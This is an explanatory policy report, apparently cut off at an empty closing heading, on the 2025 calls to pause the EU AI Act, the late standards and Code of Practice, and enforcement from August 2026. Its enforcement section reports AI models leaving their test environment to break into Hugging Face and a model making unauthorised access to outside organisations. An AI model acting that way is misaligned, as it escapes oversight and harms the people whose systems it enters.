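# "Stop the clock": the 2025 calls to pause the EU AI Act, and what came of them

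## The AI Act's deadlines and the compliance tools that ran late

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages, the last of which was originally due in August 2027. During 2025 a group of European chief executives, several EU governments and Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and European Central Bank president, asked the EU to postpone parts of the Act. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and oversees their application, refused in July 2025. In November it proposed delaying one part, and a changed version of that proposal became law in July 2026.

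Much of the argument was about timing. The Act sets out in general terms what companies must achieve, and legislators left the practical detail to other documents. The most important of these were late, some by more than a year.

### What the Act regulates

Most duties fall on "providers", who develop an AI system or model and put it on the EU market under their own name. "Deployers", the organisations that use such systems in their work, have fewer duties. The Act also covers firms outside the EU if people inside the EU use their systems' output.

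Article 5 of the original AI Act, of which AGORA's *EU AI Act* is an unofficial copy, bans eight practices. They include scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and reading employees' or pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Another is police use of live facial recognition in public places, with significant exceptions for cases involving missing persons, imminent threats to life, or suspects in certain serious crimes. In 2026, Parliament and the Council added a ninth ban, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

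The largest body of rules concerns high-risk AI systems, which a company may sell only if they meet strict requirements. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive fields such as hiring, education, credit and border control. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. A provider can avoid the high-risk label by showing that its system does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless the system profiles people. Annex I lists existing EU product-safety laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product under one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessor's approval before sale. Medical devices and lifts are typical cases.

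Providers of both kinds of system must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of its data, keep logs and technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before the system goes on sale, it must also pass a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements.

Article 50 adds lighter transparency duties. Providers must tell people when they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious, and must mark synthetic images, sound, video and text in a form that other software can detect. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake in a professional setting must disclose it.

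Finally, the Act covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. These models can do many tasks, and other firms build them into their own products. GPAI providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also test for and reduce serious dangers and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps).

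### The original timetable

Article 113 sets the dates of application, when companies must start obeying each set of rules. It gives a general date of 2 August 2026 and a list of exceptions (text from Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*). The table follows the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* as it stood before the 2026 amendment, and adds detail on GPAI models.

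| Date of application | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Banned practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of GPAI providers, for models new to the market |
| 2 August 2026 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems; transparency duties; the Commission's power to enforce the GPAI rules |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex I systems; GPAI duties for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

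Two of these entries soften the GPAI rules considerably. Article 113 applied model providers' duties from August 2025 but delayed the Commission's power to fine them, under Article 101, by another year. Models already on the market got two extra years to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference site of the Future of Life Institute. So relatively little changed on 2 August 2025 for a company with an established model, though the public argument that summer might suggest otherwise.

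### How a harmonised standard works

Article 9 of the Act obliges the provider of a high-risk system to reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable". The Act does not specify to whom the risk must be acceptable or how to measure it. In EU product law, legislators have long set the required result and left technical experts to write the detailed specifications for achieving it. A specification that the Commission has requested and approved is called a harmonised standard.

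CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) and CENELEC (its sister body for electrical engineering) write the standards for the AI Act. Both are private bodies. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* raises this point because the drafting involves choices about fundamental rights as well as technical ones. A joint committee, JTC 21, does the work. Its experts, whom CEN and CENELEC do not pay, come from companies, universities and civil society through the national standards institutes.

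*Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022), a guide last updated in July 2025, describes the procedure. The Commission requests standards by a set date, and CEN and CENELEC usually accept, even when they doubt they can meet it. Working groups then draft the standards by consensus. The national institutes comment and vote on the full draft in an "enquiry", and if it is received badly enough, the experts may have to rewrite large parts of it. A formal vote and publication follow. A published standard has no special legal force until the Commission has checked it against the Act and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

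At that point, a company gains the presumption of conformity. If its system follows the standard, authorities and courts presume that the system meets the matching legal requirement. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, in which an authority that doubts the system has to show what is wrong with it. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so if a standard covers half of a requirement, the company still has to show that it meets the other half.

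The standards are voluntary, and companies have the same legal duties with or without them. Without standards, a provider of hiring software must interpret the Act's requirements itself (probably with expensive help), decide what counts as adequate testing or oversight, record its reasons, and accept the risk that an authority will later disagree. It still assesses its own system, because Article 43 prescribes self-assessment for most of Annex III whether or not standards exist.

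For some companies, the lack of standards also changes the procedure. A provider of biometric systems that has applied harmonised standards can choose between self-assessment and a "notified body", an officially approved independent assessor. Without standards, it must use the notified body. Some of the product laws listed in Annex I let a manufacturer skip the outside assessment if it follows all the relevant standards. For products with high-risk AI, that option now also depends on standards covering every AI Act requirement.

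As a fallback, Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" if the standards bodies miss their deadline and no standard is likely within a reasonable time. These give the same presumption of conformity as standards do. Pouget and colleagues note that, as of July 2025, the Commission had given no public sign that it meant to use this power, which is relevant when late standards are cited as a reason for delay.

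The standards would spare companies a lot of guesswork, but not all of it. Pouget and colleagues doubt that anyone will manage to set numerical limits for high-risk AI like the food-safety limits for lead, which are given in parts per million and can be tested in a laboratory. They consider the field too varied, with too little experience behind it. The standards will more likely prescribe a process, with expert judgement still needed at several points.

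### How late the standards were

The Commission made its request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, and set a deadline of 30 April 2025. That would have left fifteen months before the Annex III rules began. Pouget and colleagues say providers ideally need about a year, so the plan was reasonable, though tight given the time needed for the Commission's own check at the end.

In August 2024 the chair of JTC 21 was already speaking of the end of 2025 as the completion date for the standards. CEN and CENELEC reported "significant delays" to the Commission that September, and by April 2025 they were telling Euronews that the work would "extend into 2026" (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). Two weeks later the deadline passed, with no automatic penalty. Kroet and some law firms give August 2025 as the original due date, but the 2023 request set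 it in April. In mid-May the press obtained an internal JTC 21 timeline that showed most of the standards arriving shortly after 2 August 2026 and covering only part of what the Act requires.

The Commission then replaced the request, partly to match the final text of the Act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) covers ten areas, from risk management and data quality to cybersecurity, and sets a new deadline of 31 August 2025. That was ten weeks away, and the committee did not expect to finish the work for another year. The decision gives 2025 in both places where the deadline appears, though so short a deadline might suggest a misprint. The slides that CEN and CENELEC showed to national officials in September, which are preserved as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), give the new deadline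 as August 2026.

Regardless of the official date, the same slides projected the first standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026, a delay of 15 to 20 months from April 2025. The standards would therefore probably arrive after companies had to comply. In October 2025 the two organisations took emergency measures, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed texts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) still gave the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target, with the Commission's review to follow.

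The standards were late partly because the committee could not simply adopt existing ones. International standards for AI management mostly help an organisation protect its own objectives, whereas the AI Act protects the people a system affects. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), makes this distinction and adds that members had often struggled to agree even on which new standards to start and what they should cover. According to CEN and CENELEC's slides, the committee also attracted so much interest that many of its experts had never drafted a standard before. The delay does not look like bad faith, and standards for medical devices and radio equipment had also come late. Later in the year, governments disagreed over whether it justified postponing the law.

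### The Code of Practice

The standardisation request did not cover GPAI models. For these, the Act provided for a Code of Practice, which model providers can choose to sign and follow. Article 56 required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025, three months before the GPAI duties began on 2 August. If there was no adequate code by then, the Commission could impose common rules instead.

Some critics thought the drafts of the Code went beyond the Act, and the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission asking for deletions, according to DLA Piper's *The European Commission considers pause on AI Act’s entry into application* (2025). The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, according to Jones Day's *EU AI Act* (2025). It was ten weeks late, which left companies 23 days to prepare.

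Signing the Code helps a provider less than following a harmonised standard does, because it gives no presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code, signatories may rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but a provider that opts out of a chapter loses this benefit for the matters that chapter covers. The Code was also less delayed than the standards, arriving shortly before the rules it covers applied.

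### Who can move a date

The Commission cannot postpone the AI Act on its own authority. The Act lets it change certain details alone, such as the computing threshold for GPAI models or, within limits, the list of high-risk uses in Annex III, but not the dates in Article 113. To move a date, the Commission has to propose an amending law, and the European Parliament and the Council (where the national governments sit) have to agree on the same text. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which changed the dates for high-risk systems, went through this procedure. The old date stands until such a law is in force.

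The EU had just shown that it could postpone deadlines quickly. In spring 2025 it delayed parts of two directives on corporate sustainability, one requiring companies to report on their environmental and social impact, the other requiring them to check their suppliers for abuses. The Commission had split its proposal into one text that rewrote the duties, which was bound to take long negotiations, and another that only moved the dates. The second text went from proposal to publication in under seven weeks, one of the fastest EU procedures ever according to Inside Global Tech (2025), a blog of the law firm Covington. People in Brussels called it "stop the clock". When Poland suggested in June 2025 that the EU do the same for the AI Act, *Poland puts pausing enforcement of the AI Act on EU ministers' table* (Bertuzzi, 2025) used the phrase and traced it to the sustainability laws. The EU had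 also delayed its deforestation rules by a year in 2024.

The precedent's usefulness depended on which rules one wanted to pause. The rules for Annex III systems were more than a year away, but those for GPAI models were due to apply within weeks. Parliament's last full session before the summer break fell in the week of 7 July, and Inside Global Tech calculated that Parliament and Council would have to finish negotiating before 10 July. It called this "not impossible", although the Commission had not yet made a proposal.

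In February 2025 the Commission began a programme to simplify EU law in the name of competitiveness, using "omnibus" packages that each amend several laws at once. The first package led to the sustainability delay, and later ones covered farming, product rules and defence. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models, announced that it would use responses to a public consultation on problems with the AI Act in a possible simplification of the Act. On 6 June 2025 the Commission acknowledged that it did not rule out postponing parts of the Act in a coming package on digital law.

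## The July 2025 letter from chief executives and the rules for general-purpose models

On 3 July 2025, thirty days before the duties for general-purpose AI models were due to start, the heads of several dozen European companies asked the Commission to stop the clock for two years. They addressed their open letter to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and three of her colleagues, including Henna Virkkunen, the vice-president in charge of digital policy. Until then, large American technology companies had done most of the lobbying against the Act, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*.

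The EU AI Champions Initiative, a group led by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst, organised the letter. The group started with more than 60 companies at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Its stated aim is to speed up the use of AI in European industry.

### What the chief executives asked for

The signatories wanted the Commission to propose a two-year "clock-stop" before the Act's main duties began, and named both the GPAI duties and the high-risk duties. A two-year delay would have moved the GPAI duties to August 2027 and the Annex III duties to August 2028. The signatories did not mention the bans that had applied since February.

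The executives argued that EU rules had become "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex", holding back both European AI developers and older industries that wanted to use AI as widely as their foreign competitors did. They also pointed out that guidelines and standards were still in preparation and that the Code of Practice, due in May, had not appeared. A postponement, they said, would show investors that Europe was serious about competitiveness and leave time to simplify the rules for general-purpose models and high-risk systems, along with other digital laws.

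That last reason makes it a different kind of request, because a company that hopes for lighter duties will want the pause to last until legislators have rewritten them, and has little reason to prepare in the meantime. If a company only lacks guidance, the pause can end when the guidance arrives, with the duties unchanged. The signatories asked for both guidance and lighter duties. They wrote that they had "detailed proposals" ready, but the letter contains none of them and gives no figures for compliance costs, lost investment or cancelled products.

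### Who signed

Press reports give different numbers of signatories, from 44, the Financial Times figure repeated in Firstpost's *European firms in panic over EU's AI Act*, to 49, in Quinn's *Tech Leaders Call to ‘Stop the Clock’ on EU AI Act*. Most likely, more signatories joined after the first copies went out. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* lists 50, and the initiative's own site later showed 58. The eight additions include the image-software companies Freepik and Photoroom, the Dutch Startup Association, and ASD, the trade association of Europe's aerospace and defence industries. Reporters may also have counted differently, since four of the 50 names are not companies (one is the initiative itself).

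Kroet, in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*, listed Siemens among the signatories, but the company that signed was Siemens Energy, a separate business that makes turbines and grid equipment.

Most of the 58 companies, such as Airbus, Lufthansa, BNP Paribas, Carrefour and Mercedes-Benz, use AI more than they build it. The GPAI duties fall on model providers, of which the clearest examples on the list are Mistral, a French developer of language models, and Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models. These duties would affect the other companies mainly through the price and availability of the models they buy. Some stood to gain, because a model provider must give technical documentation to firms that build on its model.

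### The other industry appeals

A group of founders and investors had published a similar letter three days earlier. Johannes Schildt, who founded the Swedish health company Kry, drafted it after Sweden's prime minister called for a pause, and close to 30 people signed, according to Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025). They included a co-founder of the coding company Lovable and the chief operating officer of Synthesia, which makes AI video. Julia Elf, Schildt's partner in a new venture, told Sifted that big companies could afford lawyers and compliance staff while startups might leave Europe or lose investors. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia feared that each country would interpret and enforce the rules differently. His worry is reasonable for high-risk systems, which national authorities mostly supervise, but much less so for GPAI models, which the AI Office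 supervises across the EU.

CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Alphabet, Apple and Meta, made its appeal on 26 June, as EU leaders met in Brussels. It asked for a pause of no fixed length, until "all missing elements" were in place, and said the GPAI rules in particular lacked essential guidance. Kroet reported that Google and other companies sought only a grace period for complying with the Code.

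The US Chamber of Commerce had backed a delay on 6 June. Writing for the Chamber, Helzer and Torres (2025) argued that the heaviest burdens fell on developers of general-purpose AI, that most of these developers were American, and that European businesses could lose access to tools they depended on. They gave cost figures for small firms that develop high-risk systems (€300,000 to €400,000 at the start and about €29,000 a year per system) but none for general-purpose models.

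Meta had asked for a pause of at least two years even earlier, in a paper it sent to Germany's digital ministry on 19 May 2025, now in the German parliament's register of lobbying (Lobbyregister, 2026). Its main objection was to having GPAI rules at all. Meta argued that the Act was supposed to regulate risky uses, but that legislators had also regulated the underlying technology without scientific evidence of new dangers or international agreement on how to measure them. It added that the feared systemic risks had not materialised and that governments elsewhere, including those of the US, the UK and Japan, had chosen a lighter approach. Meta saw the late Code as a symptom of a bad law. It wanted the pause so that the EU could review the whole Act, so better guidance would not have met its demand.

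### The Commission's refusal

The Commission answered the chief executives the next day, at a press conference on 4 July. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said "there is no stop the clock" and also ruled out a grace period or a pause. He explained that the deadlines were set in a legal text, as Foo reported in *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*.

This was correct but did not fully address the signatories' request that the Commission propose a change to that text, which it was free to do. Time was the more practical obstacle for the GPAI rules, since Parliament's summer break was so near. The high-risk rules were still a year away, and the Commission kept open the possibility of proposing a change to them. Another spokesperson said that "all options remain open" for the coming package on digital law, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on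 AI Act implementation timeline*.

### The reply from civil society

On 9 July, 43 organisations and nine individuals, most of them academics, wrote to Virkkunen and two other commissioners to oppose any delay. EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) has the full text. The signatories include Amnesty International, the European consumer organisation BEUC and EDRi itself, a network of digital rights groups.

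Civil society groups wrote that there was no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary or would work, and they asked for a full impact assessment and a public consultation before any change. This criticism was fair with respect to the GPAI rules. The chief executives had offered no evidence, and the evidence in the other appeals came mostly from the high-risk debate. The groups did not estimate the harm a delay would do either, but they were defending a law that legislators had already adopted, so it seems reasonable to expect more proof from those who wanted to change it.

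Their second argument was about legal certainty, which the companies also claimed to want. Both sides had a point, because a provider cannot plan well around a duty whose practical meaning is unknown or a date that may move. A delay also penalises companies that have already spent money on preparing. Which concern weighs more depends on how soon the guidance will come. For GPAI models, it came the day after the civil society letter.

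The groups also warned that a pause would open the way to weaker rules. They said the Commission had set out to simplify the sustainability laws and ended up greatly reducing what those laws covered, and that "even 'targeted changes'" to digital law might go the same way. The warning had some basis, because the companies had themselves given further simplification as a purpose of the pause. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, found a delay acceptable, IAPP reported, but worried that the law would lose momentum if the delay was long.

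### Did the GPAI rules need a pause?

The chief executives' most concrete reason for a pause was the missing Code, which was published a week after their letter. That left 23 days before the rules took effect, which was too short a time to introduce new security measures, for example, and the European Commission acknowledged that signatories might need longer to carry out everything in the Code. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the one-year wait for enforcement applied to requests for information, access to models and recalls as well as to fines. Providers of new models therefore had legal duties from the first day but about a year to work out the details with the AI Office, which gave them much of what a shorter pause would have.

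The broader argument about competitiveness is harder to test. Helzer and Torres noted that only 13.5% of EU enterprises used AI in 2024, while 98% of small American businesses used at least one "AI-enabled tool". These are different measures, and the European figure dates from before the GPAI duties applied. Companies may have held back because they expected the rules, but the figure cannot show that. Meta cited a survey in which just 20% of European founders expected the Act to help their business. The other 80% did not necessarily expect harm, and the question covered the whole Act, not just the GPAI rules.

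The American and European versions of the argument are also in some tension. If US companies carry most of the GPAI burden, as the Chamber said, a pause would mainly have helped the competitors of Mistral and other European developers. European users of American models might still have benefited. Fixed compliance costs could also weigh more on a small European developer than on Google, as the founders argued. Nobody in the debate quantified these effects for GPAI models, so the claim that the rules would hurt Europe's competitive position remained plausible but unproven.

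### Who signed the Code

Most of the best-known developers signed the Code. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* names Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Mistral among the first 26. The European Commission's list has 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Mistral and Black Forest Labs. Mistral and Black Forest Labs had also backed the chief executives' letter. Two of the European companies that the GPAI rules affected most directly therefore decided that they could work with the Code, though their signatures do not prove that it was cheap or well designed.

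Meta refused to sign the Code, saying that it restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies must still show by other means that they meet the duties covered by the parts they did not sign.

### The demand in 2026

Meta renewed its demand for a pause in 2026, while Parliament and the Council were amending the Act. On 26 March it sent the German digital ministry a two-page paper, *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, which Lobbyregister's *Vereinfachung der Digitalgesetzgebung* (2026) records as a submission from its German subsidiary. Meta asked for a pause of the full Act, including the GPAI rules, until at least August 2028, which it said would allow a review focused on competitiveness. It gave no example of a delayed model or a lost investment. If the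 first year of GPAI duties had kept models out of Europe or driven away investment, one would expect the companies that wanted a pause to have brought it up during the amendment process.

Other parts of industry had narrowed their requests. ERT's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*, from March 2026, calls for a separate law to postpone "upcoming" deadlines. The GPAI duties had already applied for seven months by then, and the statement's examples and costs concern high-risk products such as machinery and medical devices. In April, 15 industry associations asked for more time to label AI-generated content, according to MLex's *Tech companies request more time to implement EU's AI rulebook* (2026). In *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband), which had signed the chief executives' letter, broadly welcomed the Commission's plan to amend the Act, though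 that plan did not change the start date of the GPAI duties.

None of this shows that the rules did no harm. A company may drop a product without announcing it, and investment decisions are hard to trace to one law. The first year was also an easy test, because the Commission could not yet impose penalties.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2026, as planned. The AI Office can now demand documents, test models and order a provider to reduce risks, as 高 (2026) sets out in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. In serious cases it can have a model taken off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

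The Office used the mildest of these powers first. On 24 August it sent GPAI providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents GPAI providers, had found the Office very cooperative until then. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, and went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). The Office also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers.

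The request was urgent because OpenAI had confirmed in July that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, and he urged the Office to be more active. On 11 September Regnier, who had announced the refusal a year earlier, told AI providers to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

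In October Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office had judged the documents volunteered by the two companies to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

With the two-year pause, the GPAI duties would not have applied until August 2027, so the Office could not have enforced them during these incidents. The incidents also weaken Meta's 2025 claim that the feared risks had not materialised, although break-ins during tests are far from the worst dangers the rules address. It is less clear how useful the Office's powers are in such cases. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents, as Constantin (2026) noted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. By early December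 2026, the Office appeared not to have fined any GPAI provider or restricted a model.

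## Governments and Mario Draghi ask for a pause of the high-risk rules

The chief executives wanted to delay both the rules for general-purpose models and the high-risk rules. Most of the governments that called for a delay in 2025 cared more about the high-risk rules, which depended on standards that were running late and were fourteen months away in June. They did not agree on how long the delay should be, and several never said.

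| Date in 2025 | Government | Rules to delay | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June | Poland | Any rules whose compliance tools are missing | Until the tools exist |
| 6 June | Czech Republic | Parts of the Act not yet in application | Two years |
| 6 June | Germany | Rules affected by late standards | Not specified |
| 25 June | Sweden | The Act's remaining stages | Not specified |
| 10 October | Denmark | High-risk rules | Not specified |
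| 18 November | France and Germany | High-risk rules | 12 months |

### From Poland's note to the Franco-German call

Poland held the rotating presidency of the Council in the first half of 2025 and wrote a note on simplifying digital law for a ministers' meeting on 6 June. The Council of the EU's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025) lists stop the clock in a long table of ideas that Poland had collected from stakeholders and offered "for further analysis". The entry covers laws whose standards or other compliance tools are not available, with the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act (on the security of digital products) as examples. It specifies no length for the pause and does not single out the high-risk rules. Bertuzzi and others read the note as a Polish proposal to delay the AI Act, but its wording is more cautious.

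At the meeting, Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, publicly argued for the idea, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts*. Five days later, he told Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready*, that rules should wait only if their compliance tools were missing on the day they were due to start, including the GPAI rules if the Code of Practice was late. No amending law could pass by August, so he suggested that the Commission might informally agree not to take governments to court in the meantime. Standerski also saw a problem with every version of the idea, because some people feared that rules tied to the arrival of standards would never start, while others expected that a fixed delay of, say, six months would leave everyone in the same position.

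The Czech deputy industry minister, Jan Kavalírek, asked for a two-year pause. Andrews's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* reports that it would cover everything not yet in place, including the rules for general-purpose AI, while heise online's *AI Regulation* reports that it would cover only some of the remaining parts. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, was open to extending the deadlines because the standards were late. Spain's minister, Óscar López, supported simplification but said the task was "synchronizing our clocks", not stopping them. He said regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test AI systems under an authority's supervision, could help them comply.

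Virkkunen told the ministers that the EU "should not rule out" delaying parts of the Act if the standards and guidelines were late. But she added that the discussion of a delay had already created uncertainty and made companies less willing to engage with the rules.

Later that month Ulf Kristersson of Sweden became the first head of government to call for a pause. His office confirmed on 25 June that he would raise the proposal with other EU leaders that week, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure*. Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?* reports that he had told the Swedish parliament it was confusing to bring the Act into force without common standards. In July he wrote to von der Leyen asking for a grace period, according to MLex's *Sweden has wishlist for EU digital, AI laws simplification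 package* (2025).

Denmark took over the Council presidency in July and continued to raise the idea of a pause after the Commission refused one that month. In a note of 23 September it asked the other governments whether the late standards could justify a pause, and they were divided, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act*. On 10 October the Danish digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, called a pause legitimate because companies lacked the standards and guidelines they needed. Stieffatre's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause* quotes her as saying "It's our fault if we're not ready" and lists the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal among the supporters of a pause.

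France and Germany backed a 12-month delay of the high-risk rules on 18 November, according to *12-month delay for EU AI Act's high-risk regime* (Brandstätter, 2025), which reported from a conference in Berlin. A leaked draft of the Commission's proposal, due the next day, already delayed the Annex III rules by 16 months, four months longer than the two governments were asking for.

*France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (Armangau and Genovese, 2025) reports that the ministers' reasons also went beyond standards. The French minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said the Act's uncertainties were slowing innovation while the United States and China led the race. Wildberger said he preferred a "learn-by-mistakes" approach, in which companies build products first and then check carefully whether they are safe. In June he had mentioned only late standards, but an objection to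 checking risks in advance would remain after the standards arrived.

### What Draghi asked for

Draghi's position was closer to Wildberger's later view than to the standards argument. His 2024 report on European competitiveness had already named the AI Act as a burden on technology companies (Lazaro Cabrera, 2025, *Europe's Deregulatory Turn Puts the AI Act at Risk*). On 16 September 2025, he spoke at a conference in Brussels on what the EU had done with that report.

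The speech covers the Act in three short paragraphs. Draghi (2025), in *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, called the Act a source of uncertainty but said that the first rules, including the bans, had "landed without major complications". He said that codes of practice signed by most major developers, together with the Commission's August guidelines, had clarified responsibilities. But he wanted the high-risk stage, which covers areas such as critical infrastructure and health, to be "paused until we better understand the drawbacks". More broadly, he wanted enforcement to rest on "ex post assessment", which judges models by their real-world capabilities and demonstrated risks.

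Draghi asked for a pause of only the high-risk rules, although the headline of Kroet and Genovese's *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks* could suggest that he meant the whole Act. Six days later, a Commission official, Yvo Volman, told members of the European Parliament that there would be no "overall moratorium", according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). This did not rule out the narrower pause Draghi had proposed. *EU keeps buying time on AI Act's potential pause* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission was still undecided about the high-risk rules on 7 October.

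Draghi did not mention standards. He also did not say how long the pause should last, what the drawbacks were, or who would decide when the EU understood them well enough. His preference for assessment after the fact would require a different law rather than a later start date, because the high-risk rules oblige providers to check their systems before sale.

None of the figures in Draghi's speech measures an effect of the AI Act. He said that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, had raised the cost of data for European firms by about 20% compared with American ones. At most, this gives a reason to suspect that another demanding digital law will be expensive too. He also said that the US had produced 40 large foundation models in 2024, China 15 and the EU 3. No duty under the AI Act applied yet that year, and such models fall under the GPAI rules, which he did not ask to pause.

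The EU would also probably struggle to learn the drawbacks of rules that nobody has to follow. Draghi could say that the bans had caused no major complications because they had already applied for seven months. Researchers could estimate the GDPR's effect on the cost of data only after companies had begun to obey it. The EU can learn some things in advance, such as what companies spend on preparing or where two laws require the same paperwork, and a sandbox can show whether a requirement works for a particular product. But it will mostly have to wait until the rules apply to see whether companies withdraw products or whether a hiring system treats applicants better.

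The EU could still learn from a pause if it used the time for trials, perhaps by applying the rules to one sector first. Draghi did not propose this. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) agrees with him that the high-risk rules are too demanding, and criticizes the delay eventually adopted for only giving Brussels more time.

### The case from missing standards

Small companies had a better argument. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small and medium-sized technology firms, made it in *Help Europe Lead in AI*, an open letter to von der Leyen and Virkkunen. The Alliance asked them to delay the high-risk rules until August 2027 at the earliest, and in any case until six months after all relevant standards, sandboxes and guidance were working. It wrote that only 15 of 45 standards had appeared, that only one member state had a working sandbox, and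 that 8 of 27 had designated market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether AI systems obey the Act.

The letter is undated but was probably written in late October or the first half of November 2025, after Draghi's speech and well after the chief executives' letter. Its figures match a report that the Alliance published on 22 October 2025, going by MLex's *AI Act’s enforcement is behind schedule, European Digital SME Alliance says* (2025), and it links to an analytical report that is most likely the same one. Its signatories were still asking for a delay and did not mention the one that the Commission proposed on 19 November.

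The argument for a pause starts from the EU's decision to leave the detail of the high-risk rules to standards. Companies need time to adapt once those standards are published. Kilian (2025), who sits on the board of the German AI Association and runs an AI testing company, estimated in *Making digital regulation work* that companies would have about six months and needed at least twelve. By September, the standards were not expected until after August 2026, when the rules were due to apply, leaving companies no time to adapt first.

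Large companies can pay specialists to interpret the Act and can afford to redo the work if a later standard conflicts with it, but a small firm may have money for only one attempt. Toffaletti (2025), in *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*, writes that small firms must either guess and risk expensive rework or hold back their products. Regulatory sandboxes, a cheaper form of help, were mostly missing too. By May 2025 only Spain had one ready, and ten member states had not proposed a law to create one. The EU project that supports sandboxes was scheduled to deliver its final guidance in July 2026, a month before the rules were due to start.

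None of this was the small companies' fault, and it was foreseeable. Kai Zenner, chief of staff to German MEP Axel Voss, told Andrews that Voss and others had warned during the negotiations that the deadlines left too little time for technical standards. It seems unfair to make companies bear the consequences of a timetable that public authorities set and then missed. The request was also modest in one respect, since it left every duty in the Act unchanged.

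The Alliance's case is stronger than its figure for standards suggests. Toffaletti adds that the Commission had approved none of the 15. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards institute, ILNAS, shows that some of the published documents were technical reports, on subjects such as environmentally sustainable AI. In October 2025 a provider could not gain the presumption of conformity from any of them.

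Two details of the request fit the argument less well. The Alliance wanted everyone to wait for all relevant standards, so a single late standard could have delayed all the high-risk rules. The letter also asked for a delay for all firms, although the Alliance accepted that large companies could cope, and Toffaletti's article asked for the delay only for small and medium-sized firms. Toffaletti also cited Draghi as stressing that enforcement must not outpace readiness, but Draghi did not say this about the AI Act in his speech.

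### Objections to waiting

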